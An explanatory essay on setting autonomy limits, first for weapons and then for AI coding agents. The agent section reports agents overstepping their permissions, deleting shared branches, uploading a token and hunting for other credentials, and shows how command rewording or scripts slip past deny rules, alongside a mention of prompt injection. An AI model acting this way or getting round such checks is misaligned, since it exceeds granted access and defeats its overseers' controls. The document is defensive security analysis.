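The directive also requires three senior officials to approve a new weapon before formal development and again before it reaches the field. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments or targets have changed enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The directive exempts systems like Aegis and Phalanx when an operator supervises them and they defend a crewed ship or base against fast or massed attacks by missiles or other objects. The 2023 version extended the exemption to operator-supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles.

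These reviews are less of a barrier than they sound. According to Breaking Defense, a defence news site, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the process for an urgent military need, and as of 2019, seven years after the directive took effect, no weapon had needed to go through it. There was therefore very little evidence on whether the review improved anything.

### The 2026 order to rewrite it

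On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in a memorandum called NSPM-11, to update the directive within 90 days. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum also requires a review every year after that, while Pentagon directives normally need one only every ten years. Annual review should help the policy keep up with the technology, but it also makes the policy harder for weapon designers and allied governments to rely on.

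The deadline passed on 3 September. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the existing senior review as current policy, and no news outlet seems to have reported a new version by early December. The 2023 text therefore appears to remain in force.

The order's stated aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, in a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision could endanger US troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Horowitz had argued a year earlier that the main barriers were imaginary, because officials wrongly believed that the directive banned autonomous weapons or required a human in the loop. If that is right, explaining the current policy better would speed up deployment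 with less risk than weakening it.

Armed forces want to retrain a weapon's AI model on fresh battlefield data, but Wood and Hamilton point out that testing a new version can take longer than building the next one. Skipping the tests would be unwise, because even small changes to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that the review runs alongside development. This could reveal problems earlier, though someone would still have to test the finished model.

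Another dispute is over what the directive should cover. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that combines sensor data, chooses targets and decides when to strike, even if a separate drone or missile carries out the strike. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more limited update of the definitions. The directive's scope matters to people who set autonomy levels because a person may approve every strike but choose from a list of targets that software drew up.

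Congress may take some of these choices away from the Pentagon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a defence bill would write requirements on human judgment and testing into law. A Secretary of Defense can reissue a directive but would need Congress to amend a statute, so the bill would make the policy binding on the Pentagon's leaders as well as its staff.

AI vendors have also tried to set limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March. The dispute was largely about who may set the most autonomy that anyone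 can grant a system during operation. The Pentagon held that the law and its own policies should set this limit, without further conditions from the company that built the model.

### Could weapons control status govern machines?

*Machines Under Command*, published in an outlet of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the US already has the framework it needs for autonomous weapons. The responsible commander would set each weapon to hold, tight or free, as they would for a human crew. Doctrine would limit the choice according to how hard it is to tell targets from everyone else in the area. In a declared conflict in the Taiwan Strait, with little civilian traffic and large enemy warships, a commander could choose tight or free. In the streets of Tehran, the weapon would stay on hold, and a person would have to authorise every engagement.

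This arrangement has several advantages. Officers already know the three terms, and a named person is responsible for each status, which makes it easier to establish afterwards who allowed a machine to fire. The limit on the commander's choice is a pre-commitment that still leaves room to respond to events. The arrangement also fits Horowitz's rule of thumb that autonomous weapons are easier to use responsibly on a "cleaner" battlefield.

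But the definitions rely heavily on the judgment of the trained people who normally apply them. Weapons hold allows firing in self-defence, as The American Mind notes, yet the Tehran example omits this exception and has a human authorise everything. If a machine on hold may defend itself, it has to recognise hostile intent in a crowded street, a judgment that, according to the standing rules, no list can capture. If it may not, "hold" means different things for a soldier and the robot beside them, and the familiar vocabulary becomes confusing.

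Weapons free has a similar gap. Read literally, it allows fire at anything not positively identified as friendly, including a neutral merchant ship. A human crew knows that the law of war still protects that ship, and will hesitate over a contact that looks like a ferry even if nobody has listed ferries as an exception. A machine will make this distinction only if its designers have built it in and tested it.

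Weapons tight depends on the words "positively identified". For a machine, somebody has to define that phrase in terms of particular sensor readings and a level of confidence, and this hidden setting may matter more than the status itself. Two weapons could both be on weapons tight even if one requires a 70% match with an enemy warship and the other requires 99%. A commander who chose that status would be authorising very different behaviour in the two cases, possibly without knowing it.

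The essay responds to doubts about trust by arguing that the country already lets the same commanders set these statuses for human forces, and that they would be responsible for the consequences in the same way. This argument works for blame but is weaker for safety, because a commander who sets a battery to "weapons free" is also relying on the crew's training and common sense. With a machine, the commander has to rely on testing instead, which Directive 3000.09 requires and a weapons control status cannot provide.

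A status can also go out of date. If a convoy of refugees enters the strait, a human crew on weapons free may notice that the situation no longer matches the order and ask for instructions. A missile or drone that has lost its radio link can't receive an order to change to weapons hold, and may not detect that its status is out of date. The directive's limits on time and area offer some protection, so the military would need to keep them alongside any status.

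The three words could still work as commands to a machine if the force defined them separately for each weapon. Before deployment, someone would have to write down which sensor readings count as positive identification, how the weapon treats neutral traffic, whether it may ever fire in self-defence, and when its permission expires. Aegis crews already do much of this work when they write and test their doctrine packages. A captain could link each status to a tested package.

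## How preset modes and live decisions have failed in air defence

The Patriot batteries that the US Army took into Iraq in 2003 had many of these details settled in advance. Their computers held criteria for recognising hostile missiles, and their rules of engagement specified when crews could fire in self-defence. Within two weeks of the invasion, Patriots had shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In the first case, the criteria were too broad and the crew did not catch the resulting mistake. In the second, a launcher fired after an officer gave what sounded like an order to get ready.

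*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two modes: in semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each engagement, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, was told by an engineer at the main contractor that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where it is easier to mistake one object for another.

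When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles leave too little time for people to direct each step of an engagement. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came out of the war confident in the system. In 1992, Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode, but his warning had no effect.

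### The Tornado

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, puts the shootdown at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. Some later accounts give 24 March, apparently by mistake.

The ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF before takeoff and found it working. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any challenges during the mission. The most likely cause was a type of power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. The airmen knew of no fault, so they had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without IFF.

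The Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The battery's encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge got no reply. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted IFF codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. They launched a missile, which killed both men in the Tornado.

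The crew had followed their rules of engagement, and the inquiry found fault with much that others had set beforehand. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although the Army could have narrowed them to the known Iraqi threat. The crew's training had also focused on generic threats rather than false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

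The crew also had little to check the computer's label against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a nearby battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was largely cut off from headquarters; the term does not describe how the missile was fired.

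Sources disagree on that last point. Scharre (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and that the operator approved the shot. Montgomery describes Patriot in this war as running automatically under human supervision. The official summaries do not settle it. The British one reports that the crew launched the missile but does not give the mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, calls Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" but does not give the mode for either shootdown.

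Scharre's account fits the British findings better, since the crew took a minute to decide before launching the missile and so seems to have been in the loop. Both accounts could be right if crews set the mode separately for different kinds of target. Hawley's mention of a "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode" suggests this, and the computer had not labelled the Tornado a ballistic missile. In either mode, people had time to prevent the shot but did not.

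Army researchers whom Scharre cites blame automation bias, which they define as "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". An operator with this bias may still press the button, but the machine has in effect made the decision. Hawley goes further and argues that any automated system with an inadequately trained crew is really fully automated.

The diagnosis is plausible, but it can make the crew sound careless. The Army had taught them to trust the computer and had given them almost no independent information. Another crew with the same training and the same screen would probably have fired too. The main failure was therefore in the preset level, meaning the criteria and rules under which the battery could fire. Human approval added little protection because the people giving it relied on the same data as the computer.

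### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted another check before any Patriot fired. They ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. A battery then couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, much as an Aegis ship can't fire until someone turns the key.

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers at ready |
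|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Nothing fires | Fires if an operator approves |
| Automatic | Nothing fires | Fires unless an operator stops it |

While the launchers are on standby, the system cannot fire in either mode, so operators can easily forget which one is on. The mode makes a difference only when someone orders the launchers to ready, probably in a hurry.

On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare for an engagement. The battalion's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

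This kind of error is called mode confusion. A person gives a command that would be right in the mode they think the machine is in, but the machine is in another mode, where the command does something else. The officer who turned the key in the Aegis simulator also made a weapon live under a fully automatic setting, but knew it would fire.

Accounts differ on why the system reported a missile. Hawley and Scharre describe a false track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference. They suggest that, with no missile where one was expected, the interceptor's own seeker may have locked onto the nearby F/A-18. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, reports that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a missile. An early-warning aircraft had reported the jet as friendly, but Patriot did not connect that report with its own track, and the operator gave the order without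 examining the track.

The Defense Science Board's summary is closer to CNA's version, since it describes a coalition aircraft that Patriot had classified as a ballistic missile. But a CNA analyst had briefed the Board, so the summary is weaker support for that version than an independent account would be. The cause of the false alarm remains uncertain, but the accounts agree that an order to make the launchers ready led the system to fire automatically.

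There was a case for using automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and it was sensible to prepare the launchers when one seemed to be coming. The two failed in combination because taking the launchers out of standby both ended the pause and gave permission to fire. Commanders wanted a second look, but their procedure did not require one before the launchers left standby. They could have required the director to confirm the track and the mode before giving the order.

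An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted and saw hindsight bias in the board's view that there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement. A reprimand would also have left the next director in the same difficult position.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This is hard to reconcile with the right of self-defence that the standing rules protect. It was also impractical, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get approval. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

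### Two in 11, or two in 41,000

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. Counting the two friendly aircraft, Patriot made 11 engagements, and 18% of them were against the coalition's own side. Army investigators called that rate unacceptable, according to Scharre.

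Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same period, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The Board noted that some 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen eventually.

The second figure measures the danger to a pilot on one flight, but a commander deciding whether to let the system fire needs something closer to the first, which is how often the targets it selects are really hostile. That rate depends on the mix of friendly and hostile traffic as well as on the system.

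Suppose Patriot engages every real missile and wrongly fires on one in every 20,500 friendly flights. With 41,000 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles, two of its 11 shots are wrong, as in Iraq. With the same number of flights but only one missile, two of its three shots are wrong. With 4,100 flights and 90 missiles, it would make an expected 0.2 wrong shots out of about 90. Patriot is equally accurate in all three cases, but automatic fire is much easier to justify in the last.

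That last case resembles the heavy missile attacks that, in the Board's view, Patriot's automatic protocol was designed to handle. But in Iraq, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. Anyone who sets an autonomy level in advance should therefore record the mix of traffic they expect and review the level if that mix changes.

The 18% is only a rough guide to what Patriot would do in another war. With so few engagements, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The two shootdowns also happened under different arrangements, since the launchers were on standby before the second but not before the first.

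In a third incident, a US F-16 destroyed a Patriot battery's radar after the battery had locked onto the jet. Nobody was hurt. Montgomery quotes a pilot who was glad afterwards that there was "one radar they can't target us with any more". Unlike submarine crews, who could keep away from a CAPTOR minefield, aircrews had no sure way to stay safe. The Tornado was shot down even though it had followed the published procedures for its return.

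### The case for more operator control

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of Patriot's major actions, which would require changes to its software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to share data better between air-defence systems, set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and repair the encrypted IFF, which had already performed badly in many exercises.

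Operator control would probably help much less without the other changes. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and little information. With another approval step, such a crew would probably just accept the same label again.

Hawley suspects that it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, even with good equipment. Major General Michael Vane, an Army air-defence commander, described the job to the laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for hours. They also lose track of what the machine is doing, so they are slower to notice a problem and take over.

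The Army's later experience gives some support to this view. The Army added checks before firing and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but by 2017 it had not made training much longer. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

CNA objects that people misidentify targets too. Such errors led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. CNA therefore favours doing some of the work before the moment of firing. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan put more effort into learning what normal civilian activity looked like in an area, and planned alternatives such as posting snipers beforehand to reduce the need for heavy weapons. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions.

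This is encouraging evidence for deciding more in advance, but several policies changed at once, so it is hard to know which ones helped. The soldiers still made the final decision, so the evidence supports preparing people better for a live decision more than replacing that decision with a rule.

### The Stark and the Vincennes

A crew can also fail by not firing. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet launched two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship did not fire in its defence. Its Phalanx gun could engage missiles automatically, but the crew had not switched it to that mode.

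The Navy's investigation concluded that the rules of engagement already allowed the Stark to warn the aircraft and, if necessary, defend itself before being hit. The preset permission was therefore wide enough, but the live decision failed because nobody used that permission in time. The delay was more dangerous because the gun was not in automatic mode, which left the ship with no defence that would work without a decision.

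The next year, another US warship in the Gulf made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The cruiser was fighting Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. Montgomery writes that the watch team attributed a military IFF code to the flight, got no answer to its radio calls, and took the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the possible threat, and spent much of that time on the speedboats.

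The live decision failed despite good information from Aegis. The ship's records contradicted the team, showing that Aegis had the correct civilian code and had shown the airliner climbing steadily. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, 18 nautical miles away with a less advanced radar, correctly judged that the aircraft was not a threat. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated, wrote that the Vincennes's captain might not have fired if he had used only the data from Aegis.

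Fogarty also listed the memory of the Stark among the pressures on the captain. The Air Force's reaction to the Patriot shootdowns pushed in the other direction, and Patriot batteries went from firing too readily to hardly being able to fire. Both cases suggest that a recent disaster can push people towards the opposite error, which is a reason not to rewrite permissions with only the latest accident in mind.

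Montgomery argues that trusting the machine would have improved the decision on the Vincennes. This is true of the machine's measurements, since Aegis measured the airliner's height and received its code correctly. But crews need to distinguish a measurement from the label that software attaches to it. The Patriot computer labelled the Tornado a missile because the aircraft's flight profile met criteria that were too broad. The Patriot crew could reasonably have trusted the measurements and still questioned the label.

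### The Gettysburg

The crew of USS Gettysburg had much worse data when they shot down a US jet in 2024, and not only because of the unnoticed IFF failure. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been down for about three hours that evening. People on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and two jets still on their way back were tagged "unknown".

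The War Zone adds that, until shortly before the shots, the ship had to reduce its radar coverage while a helicopter landed. An early-warning aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble.

Preparation had also been poor. The air wing's air-defence briefing lacked full approval and had not reached every unit involved. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, the force reassigned some strike jets to defend against drones and missiles, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group. According to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the causes included too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which presumably means subordinates did not press their doubts.

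Permission to fire is much more dangerous if nobody can withdraw it quickly. The Gettysburg fired at two jets about a minute apart. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile reached them. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

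The Navy's public summary does not give the mode that Aegis was in, but the investigators treated the shots as the captain's decision. They found it "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that the investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The live decision failed, but faulty equipment and poor planning had made a good decision much harder. Keeping a human in the loop does not prevent automation bias when that person relies on the machine to know what is in the sky.

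### Recognising each kind of failure

After an accident, investigators can replay the recorded data to other trained crews under the same rules. If most of them would make the same mistake, the preset level is probably at fault. The preset level is also suspect if the original crew followed every rule, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did.

Warning signs often precede these failures. A rule may come from an older system or cover far more threats than the crew will meet. Frequent false alarms are another sign. Robert Riggs, a reporter who travelled with a Patriot battalion in 2003, described operators wondering whether the targets on their screens were real. Training people to trust such a system makes the problem worse.

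A live decision is the more likely cause if the right information was available but people misread it or did not act on it. To identify a misreading, investigators can compare the team's reports with the machine's records or with the judgment of another crew nearby, as they could with the Vincennes and the Sides. For a failure to act, as on the Stark, they can check whether the crew already had permission and how long the first response took. Trainers can expose both problems early by inserting a false report into an exercise to see whether anyone corrects it, or by staging a sudden attack to see whether anyone uses their authority.

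Failures of interaction are harder to spot because each part may work as intended. The Patriot director got the launchers ready, and the system fired at what it had classified as a missile. The best early test is to ask operators what a particular command will do in the current mode, then try it with the weapons disabled. If an officer expects the command only to ready the launchers, but it would also fire them, the test reveals the fault safely. Commanders should repeat the test whenever they add a temporary safeguard, because on 2 April the standby order created the conditions in which readying the launchers made them fire.

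## Setting standing limits for a software agent

A company that deploys a software agent can set the agent's permissions far more precisely than a Patriot crew could by choosing a mode. It can decide which tools and credentials the agent has, write rules about individual commands, confine the agent to part of a computer, and stop users from loosening any of these limits. Claude Code has all these kinds of controls, and each has gaps that administrators need to know about.

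### Tools and credentials

An agent acts through tools, functions such as reading a file or posting a comment. Many tools need a credential, such as a password or an access token. GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, issues a broad type of token that covers every repository, or project, the token's owner can access. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent with this token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. The agent needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

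Unneeded access is dangerous because agents sometimes do more than anyone asked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log. One agent deleted branches of shared code after misinterpreting an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. A third hit a login error and began searching the computer for other tokens it could use.

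Security engineers try to prevent this by following the principle of least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in 1975 that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They also wanted systems to refuse access unless someone had granted it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), which quotes both ideas, argues that coding agents routinely reverse this default by inheriting the user's access to files, credentials and the network once installed.

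### How a rule matches a command

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule, according to Anthropic's documentation. An allow rule lets the agent take an action without asking, a deny rule forbids the action, and an ask rule always triggers a permission prompt. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. If one rule denies every command that starts with `aws`, a narrower rule allowing `aws s3 ls` has no effect. Because this order is fixed and public, users can foresee conflicts between rules more easily than Aegis crews could.

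Suppose a team writes these rules, which are invented but follow Anthropic's syntax:

- allow `Bash(npm run test *)`
- deny `Bash(git push *)`
- deny `Read(./.env)`

"Bash" is the tool that runs shell commands, and the asterisk stands for any text. The first rule lets the agent run the project's tests. The second is meant to stop it from sending code to a shared server, and the third protects `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. In Manual mode, Claude Code would treat six commands as follows.

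| Proposed command | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `npm run test login` | Runs | It matches the allow rule |
| `npm run test login && rm -r build` | Asks the user | Claude Code splits the command at `&&`, and no rule allows the deletion |
| `git push origin main` | Refused | It matches a deny rule |
| `git -C . push origin main` | Asks the user | It has the same effect, but the text no longer starts with `git push` |
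| `cat .env` | Refused | Claude Code recognises `cat` as a command that reads a file |
| `python show.py`, a script that prints `.env` | Asks the user | No rule mentions Python, and the command doesn't name the file |

The fourth command gets past the deny rule because rules match the text of a command, not its effect. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form the agent usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A miss matters more for a deny rule because another rule may allow the harmful command to run, whereas a harmless command missed by an allow rule only gives the user an extra prompt.

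### Permission to run any Python program

Suppose a developer on this team gets tired of approving scripts and adds the allow rule `Bash(python *)`. The last command in the table now runs without a prompt and prints the passwords. The deny rule for `.env` still applies, but only to Claude Code's own file tools and the shell commands it recognises, so it doesn't stop a script that opens the file itself.

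If a developer lets an agent run Python scripts without asking, a script could also push the code, delete the project or send its contents to a stranger. A Python program can start other programs and do almost anything the user's account can do. The agent can write the script moments before running it, so the developer has approved a program that nobody has seen.

Rules for other general-purpose languages, such as `Bash(node *)`, have the same effect. Even the rule for tests carries some of this risk, because npm runs whatever script the project defines as its test, and an agent that can edit the project can change that script. A rule for a tool that runs other commands can also be too broad. Anthropic's example is `Bash(devbox run *)`, which would permit the agent to delete everything in the current folder with `devbox run rm -rf .`. Anthropic advises naming the inner command too, as in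 `Bash(devbox run npm test)`.

### The sandbox

A sandbox handles Python better because it limits what a program can do, however the agent words the command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox in which the operating system stops commands from changing files outside the working folder, and network traffic must go through a proxy that can refuse connections. These limits also apply to any script or program that a command starts. Claude Code adds the file paths in its permission rules to the sandbox's settings, so the script in the example could no longer open `.env`.

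OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also uses a sandbox that the operating system enforces, and it has no network access by default. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI lets Codex reach expected sites when its own staff use it, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands but not the agent's own file and web tools, which follow the permission rules instead. Some helper programs that Claude Code starts also run with the user's full access. To isolate all of these from the rest of the computer, Anthropic recommends running the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine.

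Anthropic notes that a sandboxed agent with network access can still leak any data it can read, and one that can write to the project can still damage it. A sandbox is therefore no substitute for withholding credentials. Someone also has to configure the sandbox for each new capability the agent needs.

### Settings that users cannot loosen

Developers can edit their own rules, so a company that wants to bind them has to use managed settings, which an administrator sends to every machine. Anthropic explains that these override developers' personal and project settings, except in a few cases where a stricter value takes precedence. A deny rule in any file also overrides an allow rule in any other. Developers can therefore tighten the limits but cannot lift an administrator's ban by adding an allow rule. The US standing rules of engagement likewise make it easier to tighten limits than to loosen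 them.

Claude Code merges lists of rules, which administrators could easily miss. If an administrator sends out a short list of allowed commands, each user's own allow rules add to it. To prevent that, the administrator must also turn on the `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` setting. Another setting disables bypass mode, in which Claude Code skips its permission prompts.

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates Codex's requirements, which users cannot override, from its managed defaults, which users can change during a session but Codex restores the next time it starts. Only the requirements are pre-commitments, but restoring the defaults still prevents a temporary exception from becoming permanent.

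### Why the limits belong outside the model

Developers often put instructions, such as never to push code to the main branch, in a file that Claude Code reads at the start of a session. The instructions influence what the model tries to do, but the program doesn't enforce them.

A model reads its instructions in the same stream of text as the web pages and files it works with, so later text can override an earlier instruction. Attackers can exploit this by planting commands in a web page, a technique called prompt injection. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four general-purpose agents and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted text. They propose treating the model like an ordinary user of a shared computer, whose requests the operating system checks before carrying them out. They excluded coding agents because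 these usually run under tighter control, but the reasoning applies to any limit that exists only as text in the model's input.

Enforcement outside the model also helps when there is no attacker. The agent that deleted shared branches had misunderstood its instructions, so another written instruction might not have helped, but a credential without permission to delete branches would have prevented the deletion.

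### Permissions by role

Under least privilege, an agent would get new permissions for each task. Organisations rarely managed this for their employees because changing a person's access for every task takes too much time and coordination. They settled for role-based access control. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method assigns permissions to roles. An accountant, for example, gets all the access accountants may need, even if today's work doesn't require all of it.

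Many companies now equip agents in the same way. An agent that only needs to read one invoice may then be able to send external email, and so could anyone who hijacks it. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a similar problem within a single task. An agent may need a file for only one step, but a fixed list of permissions lets it access that file for the rest of the run.

### Permissions computed for each task

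An agent receives its task as text, so software can read the task and work out the permissions it needs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested this idea on 600 invented office tasks in six departments of a fictional company. The company had 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan weighted each from 1 to 3 by risk, for a total of 31 points.

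The system grants a permission only if the department's role includes it and a small language model predicts that the task needs it. Noyan trained the model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

| Permissions granted | Risk points left per task | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All 15, for every task | 31 | None |
| Those of the department's role | 22.35 | 27.9% |
| Those of the role that the model also predicts | 4.85 | 84.4% |

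Role permissions therefore left the agent with more than four times as many risk points as task permissions did. Of the 4.85 points that remained, only about half a point came from permissions the task didn't need.

But the 84.4% also counts permissions that the system removed by mistake, which left 23% of the test tasks without something they needed. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that for a system to be usable, this should happen in fewer than 10% of tasks, and the system's precision (the share of granted permissions that tasks needed) should be at least 0.90. No version met both conditions.

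Noyan also compared the small model with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model from Anthropic. With the same thresholds for granting permissions, the small model granted an unnecessary permission in 23% of tasks and withheld a necessary one in 21%. Haiku's rates were 42% and 11%. Which model is better depends on whether excess access or interrupted work does more harm. Because there were only 100 test tasks, the small model's true rate of withholding necessary permissions could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

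A third layer of the system banned risky combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests, except in departments whose work required both. This layer added nothing when the model was working. Noyan then removed the model, as if an attacker had bypassed it, and applied the bans to the role permissions. The bans cut the risk points of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. In 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, the agent didn't need both of the banned permissions, but the bans applied because its role included both.

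Noyan's results are good evidence that role permissions are far too wide for most single tasks. They are weaker evidence that a model can safely narrow those permissions, because every test task was legitimate and came from a department included in the model's training data. An attacker who could alter the task description might get the model to grant broader permissions.

Other research has found similar errors in larger models. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked models to read a task and decide which files an agent should be able to read, change or run. According to the summary of their result in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), leading models can both withhold access that the task needs and grant access that it doesn't. If an administrator made the model stricter,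 it would grant less unneeded access but block more legitimate work.

*FORTIS* (2026) tested ten leading models on a related problem, choosing which packaged skill to use for a task and staying within that skill's limits. The models often took more privilege than they needed. But the prompts for choosing a skill included no instruction to minimise privilege, so the results reflect the models' default behaviour more than their ability to limit privilege.

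Sometimes there is no single correct set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. About 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google ones had several minimal sets, meaning sets that were enough for the task and from which nothing could be removed. Each set allowed something the others didn't, so someone still has to decide which extra access is the least harmful.

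### How standing limits erode

Careful rules can loosen over a few months of use. When a developer approves a shell command and chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves an allow rule that applies to later sessions in the same repository. An approval during one task thus becomes a standing permission that has no expiry date and that probably nobody reviews.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had loosened the agent's limits by writing their own allow rule for shell commands. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, for languages such as Python. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. Almost everyone who wrote a rule had given the agent nearly unlimited permission in the first case, and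 about half had in the second.

Many users had gone further, with some 62% having at some point used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with checks bypassed. Not all of those sessions were reckless, because Anthropic recommends bypass mode for isolated environments where the agent can do no damage. The figures don't separate these environments from ordinary computers. Anthropic also published these figures to promote auto mode over permission prompts. Still, they come from actual use and are large enough that no company should assume its written policy describes what its agents can do.

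A company can slow this erosion by accepting only managed rules and by disabling bypass mode outside isolated machines. It could also delete saved approvals every few weeks and see which ones developers still need. This would give the rules a time limit similar to the one Directive 3000.09 sets for autonomous weapons.

### What strict limits cost

Developers loosen limits partly because the limits get in the way of legitimate work. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much by running 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks, first with no restrictions and later under a strict policy based on common company rules. Under the policy, the agents could reach only listed websites, change files in only a few folders, and never act as the computer's administrator. Nobody told them about the policy, so they discovered each limit when something failed.

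Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose, by 16% to 167%. xAI's Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success, while its cost rose by only 21%. Rankings from unrestricted tests may therefore not hold under a company's own policy, so a company choosing an agent should test it under that policy.

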